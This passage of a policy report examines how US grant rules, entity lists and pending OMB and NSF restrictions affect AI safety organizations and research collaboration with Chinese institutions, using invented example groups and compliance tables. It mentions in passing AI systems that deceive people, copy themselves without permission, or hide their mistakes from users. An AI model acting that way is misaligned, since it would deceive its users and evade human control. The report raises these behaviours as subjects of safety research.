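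The same question comes up when a group sponsors a visa. The petition for several common work visas, including the H-1B for specialized workers, requires the employer to state whether an export license is required for that person, so the group needs to know what technology the person will see before it files.

Every US employer must also confirm that new employees may legally work in the country. For work under federal awards, OMB's proposal would require employers to do this through E-Verify, an online system, as well. Groups that employ recent foreign graduates under the two-year extension of work permission for science and engineering students must already use E-Verify, so the proposal would change little for them.

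### Three groups with NSF money

Three invented groups show how the rules add up. Each works on an NSF award to study how to monitor AI agents.

The California group has 14 employees, all in the United States, and five of them hold work visas. It won its award directly and named three senior/key personnel. The Boston group also won its award directly, but half of its 20 employees work in a London office that does half the research. It named four senior/key personnel, two of them in London. The Bristol group is a British charity with a subaward from an American university, and its lead scientist is among the project's senior/key personnel.

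The table shows their position in early December 2026. The pending rules are NSF's planned ban and OMB's proposal.

| | California group | Boston group | Bristol group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must file now | Disclosure forms, talent program certifications and training certifications for three people | The same for four people, including the two in London | The same for one person, through the university; a federal identification number |
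| Needs approval now | Nothing because of the visas | Moving work to another organization, if the proposal did not include it | The subaward itself, with reasons for using a foreign organization |
| Barred now | Senior/key personnel in malign talent programs | The same | The same |
| Pending rules would require | E-Verify | E-Verify for US staff; an agency finding that the London work is justified | An agency finding that the British work is justified; records of actual costs |
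| Pending rules would bar | Joint work with covered organizations on award money; senior/key personnel with posts at listed ones | The same | The same |
| Likely staff time, first year | 27 hours | 56 hours | 39 hours |
| Added by pending rules | About 20 hours | About 40 hours | About 30 hours |

Only part of the time estimate has an official basis. The government estimates two hours for each disclosure form, or four hours a person. The other figures are assumptions: one hour of training, four hours to collect and check each person's foreign contracts, 20 hours for the Boston group to document its London work, and 30 hours for the Bristol group to answer the university's questions and write reports. The estimates for the pending rules are even rougher.

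The hours of form-filling are manageable for all three. Uncertainty is the bigger problem, since a small group may need a lawyer to decide whether a partner counts as covered or whether sharing a dataset counts as collaboration. A few hours of a lawyer's advice could cost more than all the form-filling. Prabhakar told agencies to give particular attention to the burden on institutions with fewer resources, but that does not exempt small groups.

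#### The California group

The five visas make almost no difference to the grant. The group can put a Chinese citizen in charge of the project if that person has no barred ties, and it could do the same on a NASA award.

If the group applied to DARPA, it would also need a written policy against joining malign talent programs. The Defense Department's ban on work with listed institutions applies only to universities, so it would not directly bind the group. The bills that Representative Moolenaar and Senator Banks introduced in May 2026 would extend the ban to groups like this one.

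Staff visas would matter more if federal funding stopped. According to the law firm Schwabe, OMB's proposal would let an agency suspend work for up to 90 days or end an award that no longer fits the agency's priorities. An employer generally has to keep paying H-1B workers even when it has no work for them. If it dismisses them, they usually have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change their status or leave the country. A group that pays visa holders from a federal award would therefore need about three months of their salaries in reserve to get through a full suspension.

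Two other parts of the proposal would affect a group that shares its research through conferences and papers. According to Schwabe, award money could pay for attending a conference only if the agency expressly approved it in the award's terms. Publication charges would need either a basis in statute or case-by-case approval in advance.

#### The Boston group

The legal form of the London office matters most here. If it is a branch, its staff work for the American nonprofit, which makes no subaward. If it is a separate British company, the money for its research goes to a foreign organization.

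NSF's current grant guide says the agency rarely funds foreign organizations directly. An applicant that wants to pay one through a subaward has to explain why the foreign partner is essential and why it cannot get the money locally. The applicant would have to do this for a separate London company even if the same people ran both organizations.

OMB's proposal would reduce the branch's advantage somewhat, because agencies would also have to justify research that an American recipient's own staff do abroad. A specialist team in London might be a sufficient justification, but lower rent or a founder's preference for the city probably would not be.

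A separate company would face the same test and more paperwork, since the group would have to monitor it like any other subrecipient.

Today, NIH would not allow a subaward to the London company, which would have to apply for a linked award of its own. The branch would not need a linked award, but NIH would still count the branch's half of the research as a foreign component.

Sending controlled technology to the group's London office is an export to Britain, even if the recipient is American. If a Chinese citizen in that office then sees it, the group may also need to consider the rules for exports to China.

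#### The Bristol group

The Bristol group reports to the university rather than to NSF. Its lead scientist files the same forms as an American colleague, including a list of British grants and unpaid posts.

Under the planned NSF ban, the lead scientist would have to give up any post at a listed Chinese university. A visiting researcher on leave from such a university could not join the NSF-funded work, because the ban covers employees of listed institutions. The visitor could still work on the group's other projects.

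OMB's proposal would also stop the university from paying a fixed sum for each set of tests under the subaward, and would require it to show why the work had to happen in Britain.

Another clause in the proposal could trouble policy groups in any country. According to Schwabe, it would require a university to ensure that its subrecipients did nothing that "could significantly damage the reputation" of the university, the agency or the federal government. A safety group that published a harsh assessment of American AI policy might make a cautious university nervous. The clause does not define reputational damage, so the university would have to guess how the agency would react.

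Under an NIH award, the Bristol group could not be a subrecipient and would need its own linked award. The Defense Department could allow a British subrecipient, but its reviewers would check the lead scientist's ties.

### Why private money does not always free a group

A group can meet a limit on award funds, such as OMB's section 200.220, with good bookkeeping. But keeping federal overhead money out of a privately funded project could be awkward if one finance manager and one office serve all of the group's projects.

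A limit on people is harder to avoid. Suppose the group's lead scientist spends one day a week on the NSF award and four on foundation-funded work. Under NSF's planned ban, the scientist could not hold a post at a listed university on any of those days. A listed Chinese company could not support the scientist's other research either, even with money kept separate from the federal account.

The group could name somebody else as the project's lead, because this limit covers only senior/key personnel. A large university can do that easily, but a group with three experienced researchers may have nobody else to name. The group also cannot leave the scientist off the form if that person directs the work.

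Private donations also come under federal terms when a federal agency distributes them as grants. Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million for its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, and the grant winners accepted federal terms for research that a private donor had partly funded. A donor who wants researchers to remain free to work with foreign partners can avoid attaching those terms by funding the researchers directly.

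OMB's proposal adds a less direct risk. It would let agencies consider applicants' affiliations with organizations whose activities, in the words of OMB's explanation, "undermine public safety or national security". A privately funded partnership could therefore count against a group before it received any federal money. OMB says recipients may still pay for foreign collaboration themselves, but the proposal does not explain how agencies should reconcile that permission with their review of affiliations.

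### What a group can do

**Declining federal money** is the simplest response, and for many AI safety groups it would cost little. In October 2026, Epoch AI received $22.7 million in general support from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. That is more than twice the total NSF awarded to the 11 projects in its safety program. A group without federal awards would not have to file disclosure forms or limit its researchers' foreign posts to satisfy a funding agency.

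An organization that declines federal funding would still have to follow export controls, sanctions and immigration law. It would also depend more on a few donors, whose priorities can change as quickly as an agency's. Federal safety grants go mainly to universities, and the organization could not take a subaward from a university without accepting the award's terms. A group that wants to work with academic researchers may therefore find it hard to avoid federal grant terms completely.

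An organization can avoid the grant rules by selling a service to the government instead of taking a grant, as SecureBio does, though the contract has its own security terms. This works better for a defined product, such as a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, than for open-ended research, because the agency decides what to order.

A separate legal entity can hold the federal awards while a sister organization uses private money for foreign work. This makes it easier to show that no federal money paid for the foreign work. Award terms that bind only the recipient would also not apply to the sister organization.

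The separation is weaker if the same people work for both organizations. A scientist who leads an NSF project at one would still be subject to NSF's limits on positions and support while working at the other, and would have to disclose both jobs. The group would also pay for a second board, payroll and set of accounts. A second organization might make sense for a group with several million dollars a year in federal awards, but probably not for one with a single grant.

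Hiring foreign researchers as consultants looks attractive because NIH's halt on foreign subawards did not cover consultants. FAR.AI, an AI safety group, already uses both employees and independent contractors. A consultant in London could review a test or advise on statistics for a few days without becoming a subrecipient.

Under the Uniform Guidance, the substance of the relationship matters more than what the agreement is called. If the consultant designs the experiments and leads part of the project, an agency could treat that person as senior/key personnel and require the usual disclosures. NSF's guide asks applicants to justify a foreign consultant on the same grounds as a foreign subaward. At NIH, the consultant's work could still count as a foreign component.

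Consulting is also a poor way to employ someone in the United States on another employer's H-1B visa, which normally permits work only for that employer. Consultants are useful for short, defined tasks, but a group that relies on them for half its research has the same problem as a group with a London office, and less control over the staff.

Declining federal awards is probably the best of these choices for a group with secure private funding and many foreign partners until the rules stop changing. A group with few foreign ties has much less reason to decline, since complying with the current requirements would take it only a few working days a year.

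### British and Canadian funding

Governments in Britain and Canada have been more willing to fund AI safety across borders. Britain's AI Security Institute describes its Alignment Project as a global program. The project's total support had reached £27 million by the time its first 60 grants were announced, and its backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute and companies such as Anthropic. CIFAR, a Canadian research organization, says Canadian researchers have won some of the money.

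The British government also pays for work led from abroad. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *International Resource* (2025) records a £720,000 contract with Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, to deliver the International AI Safety Report. According to CIFAR, a government-funded project on information integrity in Canada includes researchers from FAR.AI, the American company Goodfire and Cornell University. By contrast, a US State Department call for research on the dangers of advanced AI, including misalignment, was open only to organizations based in the United States, according to Granted's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research and Development (R&D) Safety and Security*.

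Despite this openness, the money can still come with security terms. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, expects institutions to check their foreign partners and manage the risks. It has generally left the decision to them instead of banning every institution on a list. The AI Security Institute's security terms for its own grants are less clear, so a foreign group should read the agreement before assuming that they match UKRI's.

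British rules depend more directly on nationality in one respect. Citizens of many countries, including China and India, need government clearance before they begin postgraduate study or academic research in certain sensitive subjects, while citizens of the United States, Canada, the European Union and several other allies are exempt. A Chinese and a Canadian researcher with the same ties would be treated alike on an American disclosure form but differently under the British clearance scheme.

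Canada's rule is closer to NSF's planned ban. Since May 2024, its Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern has applied to grants from the three main federal research agencies and the Canada Foundation for Innovation. These funders refuse an application if it aims to advance a sensitive technology, such as AI, and a researcher on the funded work is currently affiliated with, or supported by, a listed institution. The original list had about 100 institutions, most of them Chinese.

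The Canadian policy is narrower than NSF's plan because it depends on what the research is for. It would cover a project that aims to advance machine learning, but generally not one that only uses existing AI tools to study another subject. A researcher with an honorary title at a named Chinese university could keep it while using a language model to sort historical documents, but not while developing a new way to train one. NSF's ban would require the researcher to give up the title in both cases if the university was on its lists.

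## Work with China on AI safety under the rules, 2023 to 2026

American and Chinese AI safety researchers meet at private dialogues, contribute to international reports and write papers together. The dialogues and reports appear to use little US grant money. The rules are more likely to affect joint technical papers, because federal grants often pay the professors and students who write them.

### What exists and who pays

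The best-known channel is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where senior scientists from China and the West agree on public statements about extreme risks from AI. The first meeting took place near Oxford in 2023, followed by meetings in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and Shanghai in July 2025. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner and dean at Tsinghua University, among the signatories. In Shanghai the scientists discussed AI systems that deceive people and called for cooperation to keep advanced systems controllable.

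The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit, runs the dialogues. It began as a project of FAR.AI, its fiscal sponsor until it became independent in the second half of 2024, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. FAR.AI lists no US agency among its main supporters, so the early dialogues probably did not depend on federal grants. It is less clear who has funded the dialogues since then. Chinese institutions have helped as hosts, with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence doing so in 2024 and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is also dean, in 2025.

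Foreign governments support some of the other work. Britain pays for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the latest in a series that reviews the evidence on AI risks. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2024 interim edition as a collaboration among 30 countries, including the United States and China. Singapore's government hosted the April 2025 meeting that produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities. Its contributors came from American AI companies and universities, and from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

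Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organization, brings Chinese and foreign researchers together at events in China and publishes an English-language newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. It says it is independent of government funding.

Joint papers vary more in cost. In 2024 Bengio, Hinton, Yao and several professors at American universities published an article in *Science* that called for stronger safety measures. An article like that needs little money, but a technical paper can take months of a student's time and a lot of computing, so its authors are more likely to need a grant.

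The two governments have done much less together. They held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China announced that the two leaders had agreed to a new government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House had not formally announced it, although Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had more or less confirmed it in interviews. It is unclear whether the two governments have held any talks under the new dialogue since.

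Officials from both countries also attend larger meetings. In the summer of 2026, the United Nations brought together all 193 member states in Geneva for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) gave a gloomy account of that summer's meetings.

The older US-China science and technology agreement offers AI safety researchers little help. The governments renewed it for five years in December 2024, but limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies such as AI. The agreement is also not a statute, so it probably would not satisfy the exception in OMB's proposed section 200.220 for activities that a federal statute expressly authorizes.

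### Which Chinese partners are on the lists

Under NSF's planned ban, whether a collaboration is allowed would depend on who the partner is. The table checks the main Chinese institutions in AI safety against three of the lists. USC's *Department of Defense (DoD) 1286 List* reproduces the Section 1286 list of 23 July 2026, and the Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives the Section 1260H list of June 2026. A dash in the last column does not prove that an institution is absent from the Entity List, because that list is long and changes often.

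| Institution | Part in AI safety | Section 1286 | Section 1260H | Entity List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | Yao and other signatories of the dialogues | No, but one of its centers is | No | – |
| Peking University | Research on aligning language models | No | No | – |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University | Research on the safety of AI agents | Yes, added July 2026 | No | – |
| Fudan University | A center on AI governance | Yes, added July 2026 | No | – |
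| Chinese Academy of Sciences | Contributors to the Singapore Consensus | Yes, with "select affiliates" | No | Some institutes |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | A framework for managing risks from advanced models, with Concordia AI | No | No | – |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Co-host of the 2024 Beijing dialogue | No | No | Yes, since March 2025 |
| Zhipu | Signed international safety commitments in 2024 | No | No | Yes, since January 2025 |
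| Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent | Develop leading models | No | Yes | – |
| Huawei | Develops models and AI chips | No | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Develops leading open models | No | No | – |

Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’* reports that 88 of the 130 institutions on the Section 1286 list are in mainland China. NSF plans to use 12 lists, so a university would have to check even an apparently unlisted partner, such as Peking University, against all of them.

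The reasons for listing vary widely. The Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, listed the Beijing Academy for developing large AI models and computing chips for defense purposes, according to its *Additions to the Entity List* (2025). The academy said it was shocked and described itself as a private nonprofit research institution, according to MLex's *China's AI institute BAAI opposes US entity list inclusion*. Zhipu was also listed for its AI work, which contributed to China's military modernization, according to the bureau's *Addition of Entities to and Revision of Entry on the Entity List* (2025). By contrast, the Defense Department's published reasons for listing Alibaba and Baidu are their affiliations with two Chinese government bodies, one that oversees state-owned companies and one that regulates industry. Those reasons do not mention any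 particular AI research.

The Standard's *US blacklists Fudan Shanghai Jiao Tong universities over national security fears* reports that Emil Michael, the Defense Department's research chief, said every institution on the Section 1286 list had shown problematic behavior and many were diverting US research funding. The list does not give the evidence for each entry. Kharon, a firm that researches security risks, linked a laboratory in Shanghai Jiao Tong University's materials science school to hypersonic weapons. It also found that Fudan University's microelectronics school lists cooperation between the military and civilian industry as one of its guiding goals.

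The Defense Department's list includes Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which publishes on AI governance in China and the United States, but not the Tsinghua departments that build and study AI systems. The list also includes Fudan University, which has an AI governance center. Both centers wrote about the AI talks between Trump and Xi in 2026. Because of these listings, an American policy scholar with NSF money might have to avoid both centers, while a computer scientist could work with Tsinghua's AI college.

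The entry for the Chinese Academy of Sciences is also hard to apply. It names the academy "and select affiliates", including the Institute of Computing Technology and an automation institute in Shenyang, but not the academy's Institute of Automation in Beijing, which has a well-known AI ethics and safety group. A cautious university would probably treat the Beijing institute as listed because the academy is, but the words "select affiliates" suggest that the Department meant to leave some institutes out.

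### One shared test with two possible partners

Suppose a professor in Michigan has an NSF award to study AI agents. She wants to work with a Chinese university, either Shanghai Jiao Tong or Tsinghua, to build a test of whether agents hide their mistakes from users. Each side would write half the tasks, run them on models from its own country and help write a paper. The table shows how the rules would probably treat each choice.

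| Rule and source of money | Shanghai Jiao Tong | Tsinghua |
|---|---|---|
| NSF's terms in early December 2026, NSF money | Possible, but NSF may ask for changes after a security review | The same |
| NSF's planned ban, NSF money | Barred | Allowed if Tsinghua is on none of the 12 lists |
| Proposed section 200.220, any federal money | Barred without an exception | Almost certainly barred without an exception, because the university is public |
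| Both pending rules, private money only | Allowed, with limits on the professor's own ties | Allowed |

Even when working with Tsinghua, the professor would have to check who was on the team. NSF's ban on working with employees of listed organizations could apply to any member who also worked at the listed security center.

A partner's status can also change quickly. Shanghai Jiao Tong was not on the Section 1286 list when NSF announced its policy on 8 July 2026, but was on it 15 days later. If NSF applied the ban to existing awards, a project could lose a partner that was acceptable at the start before it had any results.

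The University of Rochester's *NSF Policy Restricting Collaborations With Certain Foreign Entities* warns that the ban will affect work with former students and postdocs who join a listed institution. If a doctoral student wrote many of the tasks in Michigan and then took a job at Shanghai Jiao Tong, the professor would have to finish the paper without her former student or without NSF money.

If a foundation paid for the work, the professor could collaborate with either university. But if Shanghai Jiao Tong gave her free computing time for the test, that could count as research support, which NSF's plan would bar while her award lasted.

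NSF's planned ban might not apply to scientists who sign a joint statement at a dialogue, because they are not obviously doing research. Section 200.220 is broader, so a professor who used grant money to fly to a dialogue hosted by a Chinese state university would probably break it, even if the meeting produced only a two-page statement.

These answers would be the same whatever the researchers were testing, from whether a chatbot gives biased answers to whether it can help someone make a pathogen.

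### How much Americans and Chinese write together

China's share of US international scientific collaborations rose from 2–3 percent in the early 2000s to 20–25 percent early this decade, the policy scholar Caroline Wagner said in Physics Today's *US research enterprise seeks to retain leadership while upping security* (2025). These figures are based on co-authorship and cover all fields.

Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 reported that AI publications with authors in both the United States and China roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021. Growth slowed to 2.1 percent from 2020 to 2021.

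Bucknall and colleagues counted how often AI safety papers by researchers at US organizations had co-authors in each foreign country. China passed Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner and stayed ahead through 2022, though most of the papers had no foreign co-author. The study assigned researchers to countries by employer, so a Chinese citizen at Berkeley counts as American. A paper with authors in the United States, China and Britain counts toward both China and Britain.

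These figures stop well before the bans of 2025 and 2026, because the data for 2023 and 2024 were too incomplete to use. *WIRED* later counted papers with authors from both countries at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found 134 of 4,497 in 2024 and 141 of 5,290 in 2025. The share fell from 3.0 to 2.7 percent, but the change is too small and the period too short to show a trend. Most of the 2025 papers were also written before the Defense Department's ban and before NSF announced its own.

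The available numbers show that joint AI research was common but was no longer growing quickly. They cannot yet show how the new bans have affected it.

### Grant rules and other barriers

Several other policies also keep American and Chinese researchers apart, and they would remain if Congress repealed every grant rule.

**Visa rules** limit who can visit or study. Since 2020 a presidential proclamation has barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to organizations that support China's military-civil fusion strategy, under which civilian research serves the military. It applies no matter who funds the visit. Separately, about 60 foreign nationals, mostly Chinese, lost access to the main campus of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in February 2025 because of a defense law, according to Physics Today.

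**Export controls** limit what partners can send each other. An American group needs a license to send the Beijing Academy anything covered by US export rules, and the government's policy is to refuse by default. The rules generally don't restrict open research. *NSF's China Entity Ban Risks Undermining Scientific Collaboration* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, makes this point against NSF's plan. But NSF can still set stricter conditions on its own funding.

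China's own restrictions on sharing information, which JASON described, would also remain, so no change in US grant rules would give an American team data that its Chinese partner is not allowed to share.

The evidence on the grant rules themselves is mostly anecdotal. A Chinese-born physics professor told Physics Today about giving up work with Chinese colleagues, often former students or postdocs, and refusing to publish with anyone who lists a Chinese affiliation. Another physicist, Peter Littlewood, traveled to China less because Energy Department officials asked so many questions about each trip. Both accounts date from before NSF's planned ban, when most of what these scientists did was still allowed. They suggest that fear of scrutiny can end a collaboration even when no rule prohibits it.

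Comparing AI researchers who have federal grants with similar researchers who have private funding could help separate the causes. Grant rules should reduce joint papers mainly in the first group, while visa limits and Chinese restrictions should affect both. The comparison would need several more years of papers, and it would miss part of the rules' effect if privately funded researchers avoided Chinese partners to protect their chances of winning a federal grant later.

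### Shared interest, leaks and legitimacy

The main argument for cooperation is that AI accidents or misuse in one country can harm the other. For example, if Chinese researchers find a way to stop an AI system from copying itself without permission, Americans are safer when Chinese companies use that method. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, according to AI Safety in China. In the United States, Singer (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment wrote that the Trump administration was right to put AI on the agenda in Beijing.

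Supporters of dialogue with China often cite the Cold War as a precedent. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the International Dialogues on AI Safety to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs discussed nuclear weapons, and credits the conferences with influencing several arms control treaties. The comparison shows what dialogues might achieve, but governments had many other reasons to sign those treaties.

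In a more specific precedent, the United States shared the basic design of permissive action links with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. These devices prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. According to Bucknall and colleagues, sharing was possible because both sides benefited and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. The precedent therefore supports cooperation on AI safety only where researchers can separate the safety method from the dangerous capability.

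AI safety research is often difficult to separate from work that makes models more capable. Training a model on human feedback makes it both safer and more useful. Researchers who test for dangerous abilities try to get the best performance they can from a model, and their techniques can improve it for other purposes. For example, telling models to "think step by step" once raised their scores on many tasks. A good test of a dangerous ability can also help a developer who wants that ability to measure progress.

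Publication weakens this objection, since a rival can read a published test without helping to write it. But partners also learn things that are left out of the paper, as the House Select Committee on China has argued about NASA research. With a test of dangerous abilities, a rival might benefit most from knowing about the failed attempts.

The other objection is that a joint project gives the Chinese partner legitimacy by associating it with an American university, whatever they study. Moolenaar called the organizations covered by NSF's ban national security risks or human rights abusers. Richard Fisher, a military analyst quoted by Kharon, said Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong produce research, technology and trained people that can support China's military. On this view, even a harmless project helps the Chinese university attract students and partners.

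It is hard to say how much prestige one safety paper brings a Chinese university, especially one already among the country's best. Public statements can also put some pressure on the Chinese side. When a Tsinghua dean signs a warning about AI escaping human control, Chinese officials find it harder to dismiss the risk as a Western concern. But this benefit depends on whether those officials listen, and the dialogues offer little direct evidence that they do.

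### Whether lists can separate safe topics from risky ones

Bucknall and colleagues judged four areas of AI safety by whether cooperation could advance AI capabilities generally, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information or give a partner a chance to do harm. They thought rivals could cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations.

| Area | What could go wrong | Work with less risk |
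|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about AI, such as how much computing a company used to train a model | Inspectors learn about a data center's hardware and security, or a partner hides a flaw in the tool | Tools that researchers develop in the open, with rewards for finding flaws |
| Protocols: shared standards and good practice | Governments use the process to promote their own industries | A common definition of an AI incident |
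| Infrastructure: shared computers and software | A partner uses the computers to build something dangerous | Software for running tests |
| Evaluations: measuring what models can do | Partners share ways to draw out dangerous abilities, or secret details of cyber or biological threats | Tests for false or biased answers |

These ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measurements. The paper did not compare the benefits of each area, and one of its two lead authors works at the Safe AI Forum, which organizes the dialogues. Still, the paper shows that risk can vary as much within one area as between areas, and that two evaluations with the same partner can carry very different risks.

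A ban based on lists treats these kinds of work alike. Under NSF's plan, an American team could not use its grant to agree with Fudan on a definition of an AI incident, although this is among the least risky kinds of work in the table. DeepSeek is on neither of the two Defense lists, and if it is also on none of NSF's other lists, the ban would not stop the team from working with it on ways to draw out a model's knowledge of biological weapons. NSF's TRUST reviewers could still object to that project, but they would be using the case-by-case judgment that NSF considers insufficient for listed partners.

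Lists work better when the danger comes from the partner. An organization with close military ties may be more likely to hide a flaw in shared software or pass on what it learns, whatever the topic. The legitimacy objection is also about the partner. For someone who thinks Americans should not lend their names to a university that helps China's military, an accurate list is the right tool.

Listing a whole university is still imprecise. The weapons research that Kharon described at Shanghai Jiao Tong was in a materials laboratory, which may have no connection to the people who study AI agents. But Kharon also found that at least five of the university's schools held licenses for military-quality work. Staff and equipment can move between departments, and an American agency has no practical way to check whether they do. That gives officials some reason to list the whole institution, even though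 it means losing harmless projects.

An agency could consider both the partner and the topic, as Canada does. But Canada treats advancing AI as sensitive, so it would refuse most new machine learning research with a listed partner, even if the purpose was safety. To do better, an agency would have to define narrower topics, such as incident reporting or checks on computing use, and allow them with some listed partners under conditions. OMB's proposed exception is a poor substitute. Even verification, one of the areas that Bucknall and colleagues thought most suitable for cooperation between rivals, would have trouble passing its no-risk test, since a partner might build a hidden flaw into the tool.
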